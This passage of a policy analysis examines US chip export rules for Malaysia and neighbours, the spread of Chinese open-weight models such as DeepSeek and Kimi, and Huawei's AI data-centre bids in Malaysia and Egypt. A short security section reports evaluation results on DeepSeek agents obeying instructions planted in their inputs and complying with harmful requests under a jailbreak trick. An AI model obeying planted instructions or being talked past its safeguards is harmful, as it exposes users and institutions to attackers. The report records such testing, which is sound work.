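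The Malaysian government had found no evidence, but this is not very reassuring because it had not yet reviewed the shipments. Still, an open investigation of one company is a narrow basis for restricting five countries. Megaspeed operated in Singapore and Malaysia, and its case gives no reason to suspect Brazil.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the new rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on publication, before the 60-day public comment period. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits on "super intelligence" (SI), the term that American agencies now use for AI. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign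 Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

The first part deals with renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Because the rule regulates the shipment of chips, BIS relies on its established power over exports and has less need of the disputed power over cloud services that the House bill would give it.

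"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. On the same assumptions as before, that many chips would need more than ten years to carry out 10^26 operations. The threshold is therefore far below what training a leading model requires, and the rule will cover many Chinese customers with more modest plans. An operator cannot avoid it by splitting one customer's computing across several data centres that share work. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. Recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies are exempt.

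Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Johnson reported that the 90 days also covered pending chip sales. Morrison Foerster, citing the relevant section, says the period covers only existing data centre services and that shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance.

The second part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements.

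The rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier. The new approach affects far fewer countries and relies on licences instead of national caps, but it still favours American cloud companies. Google can bring chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company or the Malaysian government has to apply for one.

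The vacuum Porat warned of may exist for ministries that want to own their AI chips, and those ministries have the most reason to ask Huawei for a quote. Ministries willing to rent from Google or Microsoft can still get American technology.

### Malaysia and its neighbours respond

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021. On 18 November Johari told data centre operators to comply with the American rules. He said the rules would give investors "clear direction", but he planned to ask Washington how they applied to data centres that serve third parties. Once it had an answer, his ministry would notify 117 approved projects. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported similar calls for guidance to help companies deal with the licences.

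According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He said Malaysia would reject any condition that prevented companies from China or elsewhere from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. He had told President Trump this at a recent meeting in Manila.

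Anwar accepted a condition on chips that leave Malaysian factories. The licences concern chips that enter Malaysian data centres, so his acceptance does not settle how Malaysia will handle the licence conditions, but his reasoning probably applies to both. He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, and he mentioned Nvidia and a $15 billion Google project as examples of the investment at stake.

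By 6 December Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar, had sent two ministers to ask chipmakers how the restrictions would affect them, because tens of thousands of workers could be involved. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he had raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and might do so with Indonesia's president. He hoped Southeast Asian countries would adopt a common position to strengthen their case. "We are still negotiating," he said. Wong had called American claims that Singapore had excess capacity "misguided and wrong".

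When Washington restricted chips, Malaysia told its companies to obey and asked for talks, even though Huawei has sought government AI work there. This does not resemble the threat that Porat relayed. Malaysia had other reasons to stay on good terms with the United States, including exports there that Anwar put at 100 billion ringgit (about $24 billion). Turning to China would be less risky for a country that exports less to the United States.

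Three weeks is also too short to judge the response. BIS may not yet have ruled on many applications, and Malaysia has been careful to remain open to Chinese investors. The response may change if BIS refuses applications or delays them for long.

### Selling to China and selling to everyone else

Porat's warning is about whether American companies should sell chips freely to countries such as Switzerland and Malaysia. Dario Amodei's remarks at Davos, on the day Semafor published her warning, were about whether those companies should sell to China. Arguments about chip exports often conflate the two questions.

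The Trump administration made it easier for Nvidia to sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to Chinese customers five days before Amodei made the comparison with nuclear weapons that Bloomberg reported. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January. Its conditions included limiting shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and requiring buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. For a chip that sold 100,000 units in the United States, the limit would have been 50,000, which is about the number of H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed Switzerland over three years.

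Amodei thought the sales were a serious mistake. He argued that the United States was years ahead of China in making chips and should not give that lead away. His case is strongest if chips are the main thing China lacks. Chinese laboratories were only months behind in models, so America had the most to lose in chips. The Institute for Security and Technology reached a similar conclusion about the H200, finding that sales would give China more high-end chips than it could otherwise obtain and help it develop better models.

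Nvidia and others who favour selling reply that a ban gives Huawei a protected home market. Every Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia becomes a customer for Huawei. Those purchases fund better chips, which Huawei could later sell abroad, and the customers' engineers learn to use its hardware. This argument has some force over ten years but less over two or three, because factories that already cannot make enough advanced chips will not make many more just because demand rises.

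Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the export limits. Nvidia wants to sell the chips, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would use them and needs many of these scarce chips itself.

One can agree with Amodei about China and with Porat about other countries. Limits on chip sales to China may even help prevent the outcome Porat fears. If China is short of chips, it has fewer to export, and its labs have less computing power to build models that compete with Gemini abroad. Someone who worries about China filling a vacuum in Malaysia therefore has some reason to oppose selling H200s to China.

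The two questions are hard to separate because a chip sold to Malaysia can end up serving a Chinese company. The main disagreement about third countries is over how to prevent that. Smith proposed allowing the sales and inspecting how the data centre handles the chips. The AI Diffusion Rule combined inspection with a cap, in case inspection failed. The November rule requires the seller to know who will use the chips, and is less strict with American companies than with local ones. Inspection costs the least in lost sales if it works, and the case of Megaspeed, an established Nvidia customer, will give an early indication of whether it does.

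Frequent policy changes may drive buyers away as effectively as strict rules. Washington announced caps in January 2025, abandoned them in May, eased sales to China in January 2026 and restricted five other countries that November, while promoting American AI exports. A government planning a data centre has to think several years ahead, so it may want a second supplier in case the next rule is worse, even if BIS grants every licence it requests. Smith told the Senate that foreign customers need confidence in "sustained and uninterrupted access".

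For the five countries, much now depends on how BIS handles licence applications. A Malaysian company that gets its licence in a month has little reason to look elsewhere, but if China had chips to sell, a company still waiting after a year with an empty building and a loan to repay would have good reason to consider them.

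## Chinese open-weight models in Africa, Russia and elsewhere

Chinese AI models have spread further than Chinese products in any other layer of the AI stack. The spread began in January 2025, when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a cheap model that could compete with the leading American systems. A Malaysian company that is waiting for a licence to import chips can download a Chinese model immediately, without approval from Washington or Beijing or a contract with the developer.

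### How a model reaches a country

Many people abroad use a Chinese model without downloading it, by opening DeepSeek's free chatbot in a browser or on a phone. DeepSeek runs the model on its own servers, so the user needs only an internet connection, and DeepSeek receives whatever the user types.

Open-weight models offer a second route, because a company, university or ministry can run them on chips it owns or rents. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell what it covers. Alibaba and Moonshot AI also publish weights for their Qwen and Kimi models. A developer who takes this route sends no data to China and does not depend on a Chinese company to keep the service running.

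The download may be free, but the hardware is not. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). If each parameter takes up 4 bits, the model fills 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which gives:

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, so at least 18 chips

At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, the chips would cost $720,000, before electricity and staff. A ministry could afford this, while a small firm in Harare would rent computing power or choose a smaller model. Limits on chip sales do little to stop such a project. Even the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries import more than 90 times as many chips each year without a licence.

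Developers can then adapt the model by training it further on text in a local language or on examples of the work it will do. This takes far less computing than training a model from scratch, so a small country can have a model it can reasonably call its own.

### Singapore's model on Chinese foundations

AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, builds a family of models called SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. It trained the first versions from scratch and later adapted other developers' models, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

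Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 119 languages and dialects. AI Singapore added more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, about 0.3% of the original amount. At 4 bits per parameter, the resulting model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop.

AI Singapore picked Qwen only a few months after releasing a version on Gemma, from Porat's own company, so it already had an American alternative in use. This is weak evidence against the assumption that governments prefer American suppliers whenever they can get them, because the programme publishes versions on both foundations and so has avoided choosing between China and the United States. A buyer of data centres can't avoid that choice as easily.

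### How Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share

The best-known figures on Chinese models abroad come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, the month Porat spoke to Semafor at Davos. It estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. People in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Its share stayed low in North America and Europe, and was minimal in Israel and South Korea.

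Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft estimates AI use in each country. They start with the diagnostic data that Windows computers and tablets send to the company, and look for visits to 19 AI services. The list includes ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Alibaba's chatbot and two Russian services, Alice and GigaChat, but not Kimi. They then scale the result up to the whole working-age population:

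AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × a factor for mobile use

For the mobile factor, the researchers assume that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their web use. They also adjust for users who refuse to send data. If users in a country opt in at half the average rate, its figure is set halfway between its own measured value and the world average.

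This method is less reliable for the countries that made headlines. Misra and colleagues caution that their data is limited for Russia, Iran and, to a lesser extent, China. Ethiopia produced too little traffic for a separate estimate, so they grouped it with seven neighbours, including Sudan and Tanzania. Data from Windows computers also can't directly show phone use, which matters because DeepSeek often did well where it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026).

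The figures also miss open-weight use almost entirely. A nurse in Nairobi whose software runs a DeepSeek model on a Kenyan server never visits DeepSeek's site. Microsoft mostly measured the popularity of a free chatbot, and use of the downloaded models could be much larger or smaller.

Published figures for DeepSeek in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe conflict. Criddle's (2026) Financial Times article based on the research, *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*, gives DeepSeek 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* puts both countries, along with Uganda and Niger, between 11% and 14%. The study's text gives no number for either Ethiopia or Zimbabwe.

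A large market share can also mean few users if the market is small. The figures in the table are DeepSeek's share in the second half of 2025 multiplied by the proportion of working-age people who used any AI service in the first half. They rest on the assumption that "market share", which Microsoft did not define, means the share of AI users.

| Country | DeepSeek's share | Working-age people using AI | Implied DeepSeek users |
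|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 15.4% | 13.7% |
| Belarus | 56% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Russia | 43% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Cuba | 49% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| Ethiopia | 11–18% | 6.4% (regional estimate) | 0.7–1.1% |

On these figures, about one working-age Ethiopian in a hundred used DeepSeek.

### Countries without American services

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, Cuba or Russia in 2025, and other leading American developers also stayed out, so these countries had a vacuum in the strict sense. DeepSeek reached its highest shares outside China in these countries, which supports Porat's claim that China can supply a country when the United States is absent.

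These cases don't support the rest of her argument. American companies were absent because of sanctions, war and hostile governments, so moving faster would not have brought them back. The leaders involved also aren't the ones Porat described, who would like to work with the United States and turn to China reluctantly. The US government has chosen to accept this vacuum as a consequence of its foreign policy.

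Chinese companies did not fill all of the vacuum either. In Russia, 57% of the market went to services other than DeepSeek, presumably including Alice and GigaChat. Some may have gone to American services that people reached by disguising their location. Iran and Syria had also been under American sanctions for years, yet DeepSeek's share was only about 25% in Iran and 23% in Syria.

In Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, by contrast, DeepSeek was competing with American companies, because people there could use ChatGPT. Microsoft attributed DeepSeek's success in Africa to cost and marketing. The chatbot was free and needed no credit card, and Chinese companies, including Huawei, promoted it through partnerships and built it into telecom services.

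DeepSeek was still far from dominating those markets. It had 18% of use in Ethiopia, and most of the rest probably went to American services, since few of the other services on Microsoft's list have an obvious following there.

Many Africans are offline, so neither American nor Chinese models can reach them. Misra and colleagues found that only 9% of working-age people used AI in 15 countries with low internet access. Among those who were online, 23% did, slightly above the 20% average elsewhere. In Zambia, 12% of the working-age population used AI, compared with 34% of people with a connection. People there want AI, which fits the first step of Porat's argument.

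### Brad Smith's warning

Smith drew a stronger conclusion from Microsoft's research than the data supports. He told the Financial Times that China now had more than one competitive open model, and that state subsidies let Chinese companies "basically undercut American companies based on price". He thought private investment alone would not be enough in Africa, and wanted development banks to help build data centres and subsidise electricity. He said American companies had better chips and a stronger reputation for trust, but "you always have to compete on price".

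In a CNBC interview quoted in TechRadar's *I do think we always have to think about*, he recalled that Chinese subsidies had put Ericsson and Nokia on the defensive, and said American companies would need "the support of our governments". The history of Huawei's state credit in Africa supports his argument.

It is harder to show that subsidies explain DeepSeek's success. Microsoft's study attributes that success to the free service, the open licence and promotion, and does not estimate state support. One check is to compare DeepSeek's prices with those of American cloud companies, which can run the same model because its parameters are public. If the prices are close, a subsidy for running the model can't account for much of DeepSeek's low price, although the state might still have helped to pay for training.

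Bright Simons, of the Ghanaian think tank IMANI, told Criddle that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa. He agreed with Smith about price, saying that Africans could not afford very expensive systems and so had to choose between Chinese models and an American one, Meta's Llama. Some also used small African models such as InkubaLM, he said.

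Microsoft has much to gain from Smith's proposal. It sells AI services and cloud computing, and public money for African data centres could help projects like the one it failed to build in Kenya. Despite the warning, Microsoft also earns money from DeepSeek's R1 model. It banned its employees from using DeepSeek's app, but it has offered R1 to customers of its Azure cloud since January 2025, and DeepSeek gets no share of what they pay to run it.

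### What a ministry would pay

Suppose that a ministry wants to answer a million questions from the public each month. Each question, with the background documents the model needs, comes to 1,000 tokens, and each answer to 500. Developers charge separately for the text that goes in and the text that comes out. At the list prices of late 2025, when Microsoft was measuring DeepSeek's share, the bills would have been:

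| Model | Price per million tokens in | Price per million tokens out | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | $0.28 | $0.42 | $490 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 (closed) | $1.25 | $10.00 | $6,250 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 mini (closed) | $0.25 | $2.00 | $1,250 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 nano (closed) | $0.05 | $0.40 | $250 |

DeepSeek's total is 1,000 × $0.28 + 500 × $0.42 = $490. GPT-5 cost nearly 13 times as much. The difference, about $69,000 a year, would pay several engineers in a poor country. Both companies also charge for the text a model produces while working through a problem, so harder questions would cost more.

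But the ministry could have bought GPT-5 nano for about half of DeepSeek's price. It was a weaker model, though perhaps good enough to answer simple questions, such as when the tax office opens. Whether a Chinese model is the cheaper choice therefore depends on how hard the task is. DeepSeek's advantage was greatest for work that needed a strong model but not the best one.

Small sums matter more to individuals. ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, equal to 19% of Ethiopia's GDP per person. Its free version limited how much people could use the better models.

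### The picture in late 2026

AI use appears to have kept growing even in countries that American companies do not serve, though the data for those countries is thin. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the share of people using AI rose by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The worldwide share rose by 18%, from 15.1% to 17.8%. The report has no new estimate of DeepSeek's share, so it does not show how much of the growth went to Chinese models.

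AI use grew faster still in South Korea, by 43%, and the gains went largely to an American company. Microsoft credits government policy, a craze for ChatGPT's cartoon-style images and improvements in the Korean of OpenAI's models. On a Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. American developers may be able to win more users in Africa by improving their models' Amharic or Shona, without any change in export rules.

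By the second quarter of 2026, the share of working-age people worldwide who use AI had reached 18.8%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026). The share was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, a gap of 12.6 percentage points, up from 9.8 a year earlier.

Evidence on Chinese models is patchier. Moonshot told Shontell that 70% of its usage came from outside China, but that is the company's own figure, and it presumably leaves out everyone who runs Kimi on other companies' servers. *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (杨, 2026) went further in September, but it appeared in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper. "Usage" can also mean the amount of text that models process, in which case a few companies running AI agents all day could count for more than a whole country of occasional users.

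The models have clearly improved. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that open-weight models have lagged behind closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That gap was similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and traces the lag back to DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, when it was 9.8 months. It later fell to as little as 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, from the Beijing developer Z.ai.

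*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4–6 months on those with public questions but 8–10 months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. A ministry's own work is more like a private test, so a Chinese model may be further behind on that work than in the rankings.

Even a ten-month lag may not matter to the ministry, because a model that can sort letters and answer tax questions can still do so after a better one comes out. The lag matters more for difficult programming or scientific work, where customers often pay for the best model they can get.

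American open-weight models exist, but yaroslavvb credits the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax with narrowing the lag. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson (2026) argued that leading American laboratories would be fine but that the United States needed to make open alternatives possible. This is a narrower problem than an AI power vacuum, and American companies could fix it by publishing better open-weight models.

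### Wood's argument and Porat's reply

Chris Wood of Jefferies thinks cheap Chinese models will hurt American investors most. Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* (2026) reported his warning in July, less than two weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He repeated it in October.

He argues that American companies can't recover what they are spending on AI, because Chinese developers publish models that are nearly as good as theirs and that any company can run. Customers then treat language models as interchangeable and buy the cheapest, so prices fall. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will together spend more than $720 billion on equipment and buildings this year, mostly for AI, and they and their lenders expect customers to pay well for the results.

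ChinaTechNews' *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) gives the idea some support. The outlet counted three Chinese models in two months that came close to the best American ones at much lower prices, and thought leading AI could become a low-margin business.

Porat rejected this in the October interview where she called it "illogical" to doubt the returns when Alphabet could not meet demand. Lake reports her saying that to earn a good return, a company must add enough value for its customers that its revenue grows, and must supply computing capacity efficiently.

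Her reply is convincing about the present. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% in the second quarter, to $24.8 billion, and its operating profit more than tripled, to $8.8 billion. Revenue doubled in the third quarter, after Kimi K3 came out. If Chinese models were already destroying the business, these results should have shown some sign of it.

But Wood's claim was about the long run, so today's shortage doesn't settle it. Demand and the return both depend on price. If the price of AI output fell by 90%, customers would have to buy ten times as much to keep revenue level. They might well do so, since cheaper AI makes more uses worthwhile. But Alphabet is building capacity that it will need to fill for years, and Porat concedes through her two conditions that the return isn't automatic.

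Porat and Wood could both be right, because they are talking about different businesses. A company that runs Kimi still needs chips, which it may rent from Google. Cheap open models could reduce what developers earn from selling access to closed models while increasing demand for computing. Alphabet sells both, so it is better protected than a laboratory that mainly sells a model. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes a balance in which people keep paying for the most intelligent model while open models sharply cut the cost of tasks that no longer need it. On that view, the leading laboratories can charge high prices only while they stay ahead.

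Wood expects Chinese models to take business from Gemini even in countries where Google sells it freely, including the United States. If he is right, a looser U.S. export policy will not prevent those losses.

### What influence a downloaded model gives China

A Chinese operator that leases a port or builds a phone network keeps some leverage over the customer, but Moonshot can't switch off a copy of Kimi on a server in Nairobi or raise its price. It can stop publishing new versions, but the old ones will still work, and switching to another developer's model is easy. Any influence must come through the model's answers, its security flaws, the technical habits its users pick up or the services that Chinese companies sell alongside it.

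There is good evidence that Chinese models repeat some of Beijing's views even when used outside China. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the three DeepSeek models it tested repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. This could matter in a school that uses the model to teach history, but much less in software that processes invoices.

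A country can change a downloaded model, though. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects that Beijing censors. A government with a few skilled engineers could attempt the same, or train the model to favour its own version of events. Smith's fear that AI in Africa could end up out of line with democratic values applies to a model slanted by a local government as well as to one that keeps Beijing's censorship.

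**Security.** The same American evaluation found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, that model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The agency is not neutral, and DeepSeek has since replaced the models the agency tested. Even so, the results suggest that ministries should test a Chinese model before letting it handle email or payments.

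These weaknesses would help any attacker, not only a Chinese one. Using DeepSeek's app or paid service carries a separate risk, because it sends data to China. A ministry can avoid that risk by running the model on its own servers. Microsoft made roughly this distinction when it banned the app but sold access to R1.

Microsoft's study says the rapid spread of an open model raises questions about standards and safety, but it gives no example of a country adopting a Chinese standard as a result. DeepSeek, however, designed its paid service to accept requests in OpenAI's format so that programmers could switch to it by changing a few lines of code, and they can switch back just as easily. Chinese models may gain more influence if universities teach with them and local developers publish improvements to them, but SEA-LION's history suggests that such developers can switch between American and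 Chinese base models.

Paid cloud services are the most likely source of a lasting tie. A free model attracts users, some of whom will pay its developer or a Chinese cloud company to run it for them. Moonshot's large foreign usage shows that many already rely on it in some way. TechRadar reports that Chinese AI companies have often expanded abroad through partnerships instead of building their own data centres, which is cheaper and gives local companies a stake.

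Open-weight models give China less influence than phone networks did, because China does not control who runs them. It would gain much more from a customer that also bought chips and a data centre from Huawei.

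## Huawei's bids for government AI projects in Malaysia and Egypt

Huawei has been trying to sell AI chips to foreign governments since at least 2025. By early December 2026 it had no publicly known sale, but it had come close in Malaysia and Egypt. These two cases most resemble Porat's prediction, because each government wanted its own AI hardware and a Chinese company offered to provide it.

### Malaysia's withdrawn announcement

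In May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, said the country would deploy Huawei's Ascend chips, which compete with Nvidia's. David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, used the news to defend easing Biden-era chip limits, suggesting the change had come "just in time". Malay Mail (2025) reported that officials withdrew Teo's statements within a day, without explanation. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none.

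Malaysia had good reasons to back down. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was presenting the country to Western and Chinese chip companies as "neutral territory", but he called the United States its "number one" investor. According to Fortune (2025), 60% of Malaysia's electronics exports went to the United States.

Using Huawei's chips also carried a legal risk. That month, American officials warned that using them "anywhere in the world" could violate US export controls. The officials later removed that phrase during a dispute with Beijing, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025), but the legal theory behind the warning did not depend on it.

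American rules cover some chips made abroad with American software or equipment. Huawei is on a US blacklist, so a factory that uses such tools to make chips for it needs a licence. If the factory had no licence, making the chips broke the rules, and General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows this from buying, using or servicing them. Serrari Group notes that US guidance presumes such a violation for the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but not automatically for the newer Ascend 950.

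The US government is unlikely to prosecute a foreign government ministry, but it could cut off a telephone company's access to American technology for buying Huawei's chips. The company would probably lose more without Nvidia's chips and American software than it would gain from Huawei's chips. Porat's choice between America and China leaves out countries that can't safely buy from either, because American law can stop them from buying American chips and discourage them from buying Chinese ones.

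### The 2 billion ringgit cloud

Sixteen months later, Malaysia was considering Huawei again. Bloomberg reported on 7 September 2026 that the government was leaning toward Huawei's chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to gain more control over national data (carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). The chip under consideration was the 910C, one of the models Washington had named. Stan (2026) stressed in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that nobody had signed anything and that the number of chips was unknown.

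Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company, won a public tender to operate the project. According to SoyaCincau's *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push* (2026), the company already used Huawei equipment in its cloud network, but its AI computing service ran on Nvidia chips.

A purchase by Malaysia or Egypt would be the first known case of a foreign government formally choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei offered chips to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in 2025 but completed no known exports, and Malaysia withdrew its own earlier announcement. A government could already have bought Huawei's Ascend chips quietly, and a purchase by a government that cannot buy American chips at all would not count, because it would not be choosing Huawei over Nvidia.

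Malaysia had that choice. American companies were already building data centres there, and Telekom Malaysia had Nvidia chips in service. The United States didn't require licences for chips going to Malaysia until November, so that requirement can't explain what the government was considering in September. Some officials may have feared new restrictions, but the country did not have an AI power vacuum in Semafor's sense.

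One likely motive was control over data. SAYS's *Malaysia Could Become First Country To Choose HUAWEI AI Chips* describes a wish to keep data beyond the reach of the US Cloud Act. That law lets American authorities require a cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad.

This is a good reason to have Telekom Malaysia run the cloud instead of Microsoft or Google, but a weaker reason to buy Huawei's chips. Nvidia does not hold the data its customers process, so a Malaysian operator using Nvidia hardware would have much the same protection from the Cloud Act. Buying from Huawei would instead reduce the risk that Washington will one day refuse a licence for more chips or spare parts.

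Price probably mattered too. Huawei was offering steep discounts during a worldwide shortage of memory chips, according to Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026). Сизов's *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (2026) cites a person familiar with discussions in Anwar's government, who said it saw the decision as purely commercial. Telekom Malaysia's engineers also knew Huawei as a supplier, an advantage Huawei has often had where it built the phone network.

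A government that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington would also say "purely commercial." Anwar said of the American restrictions that he did not find the law reasonable, "but how does one argue with President Trump?"

### Washington's offer to Malaysia

Trump and Anwar announced on 18 November that the United States would help develop the sovereign cloud. Washington intended to provide $50 million in financing, technical help and training, with American technology companies taking part, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026). Malaysia itself was investing 2 billion ringgit, according to the Thai business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026). The American contribution is about a tenth of that amount, so it would not pay for the project, but it might offset part of Huawei's discount.

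Stan (2026), in *‘Whoever wins SI wins’*, reported on 23 November that the White House then said its export programme would supply Malaysia with an American AI cloud. But the new licence rule had taken effect the day after the two leaders' announcement. Because Telekom Malaysia is not an American company, a supplier would need a licence to send it advanced Nvidia chips for the cloud that Washington had offered to support. Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia and three neighbours (Tanner, *Nvidia’s manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*).

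In early December it was still unclear whether Huawei had a role in the project. American companies could supply all the chips, or Telekom Malaysia could run an American cloud beside a smaller Huawei system. Refusing chips for a project Trump had endorsed would embarrass BIS, so Telekom Malaysia will probably get its licence if it applies. A long delay would do more damage here than it would with most buyers, because Huawei has already been discussing the job.

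The Malaysian case counts against Porat's assumption that governments turn to China only when Americans are absent. Malaysia leaned toward Huawei while American companies were investing heavily there, and it received an American offer two months after the news came out. Perhaps Malaysia used Huawei partly to get better terms, but the timing alone isn't enough to establish that, because the United States has an export programme to promote and may have made the offer anyway.

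### Egypt's tender

Egypt started out closer to the situation Porat described. American AI companies had not traditionally targeted the Egyptian market, and the Trump administration had not made the country a priority in its AI diplomacy, according to the Bloomberg report published in Arabic by the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. AI chips shipped to Egypt had needed American approval since 2023.

On 26 August 2026, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had answered an Egyptian government tender for AI data centres. Huawei proposed 1,408 chips from its new Ascend 950 series for a cloud to train models. Another 600 chips, either from the same series or the older 910B, would go into two clusters for running trained models. Huawei planned to build everything in 12 months.

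Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, wrote that the sale to Egypt would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips. Egypt could reduce its legal risk by ordering only 950s, since the 910B is on Washington's list.

Huawei also offered applications with iFlytek, a Chinese company known for voice recognition and surveillance technology. Their 102-page presentation described systems that would use a national population database to help recognise vehicles and people, and a platform that would show a whole city on one screen. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* adds that some of the presentation's examples carried the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security.

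The intended users included the military and surveillance agencies, so these functions may have been a large part of the appeal. It is unclear whether an American bid would have included similar functions, or whether US export licences would have forbidden such uses. If American companies decline to sell a system that tracks a whole population, China may supply it. Porat's remedy of moving faster would not change that, and many people would not want American companies to sell such a system.

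When the State Department learned of the bid, it approached Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a group to make a rival offer. Al-Eqtisadiah said this was possibly the first time the United States and China had competed directly for a government AI data centre. Officials had little time, because Xi Jinping was due in Cairo on 1 September.

### The Nvidia data centre

Xi and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi agreed during the visit to "expand cooperation" on AI. After Xi left, Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, met American data centre developers. On 9 September he announced a $1 billion AI data centre that would use Nvidia technology. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, treated the project as an American victory and a sign that Chinese technology deals in the region had more breadth than depth.

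The centre will use American chips, but none of the companies building it is American. Williams (2026) reports in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* that the three partners signed their agreements on 8 September. Vodafone, a British company, will provide cloud services and bring in business customers. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, will run the centre and rent out the chips. Egypt's Elsewedy Electric will build the centre and supply the power.

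The centre also appears to be a separate project from the one Huawei bid for:

| | Huawei's bid | The Nvidia centre |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Government, including the military and surveillance agencies | Customers renting computing |
| Suppliers | Huawei and iFlytek | Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy, with Nvidia chips |
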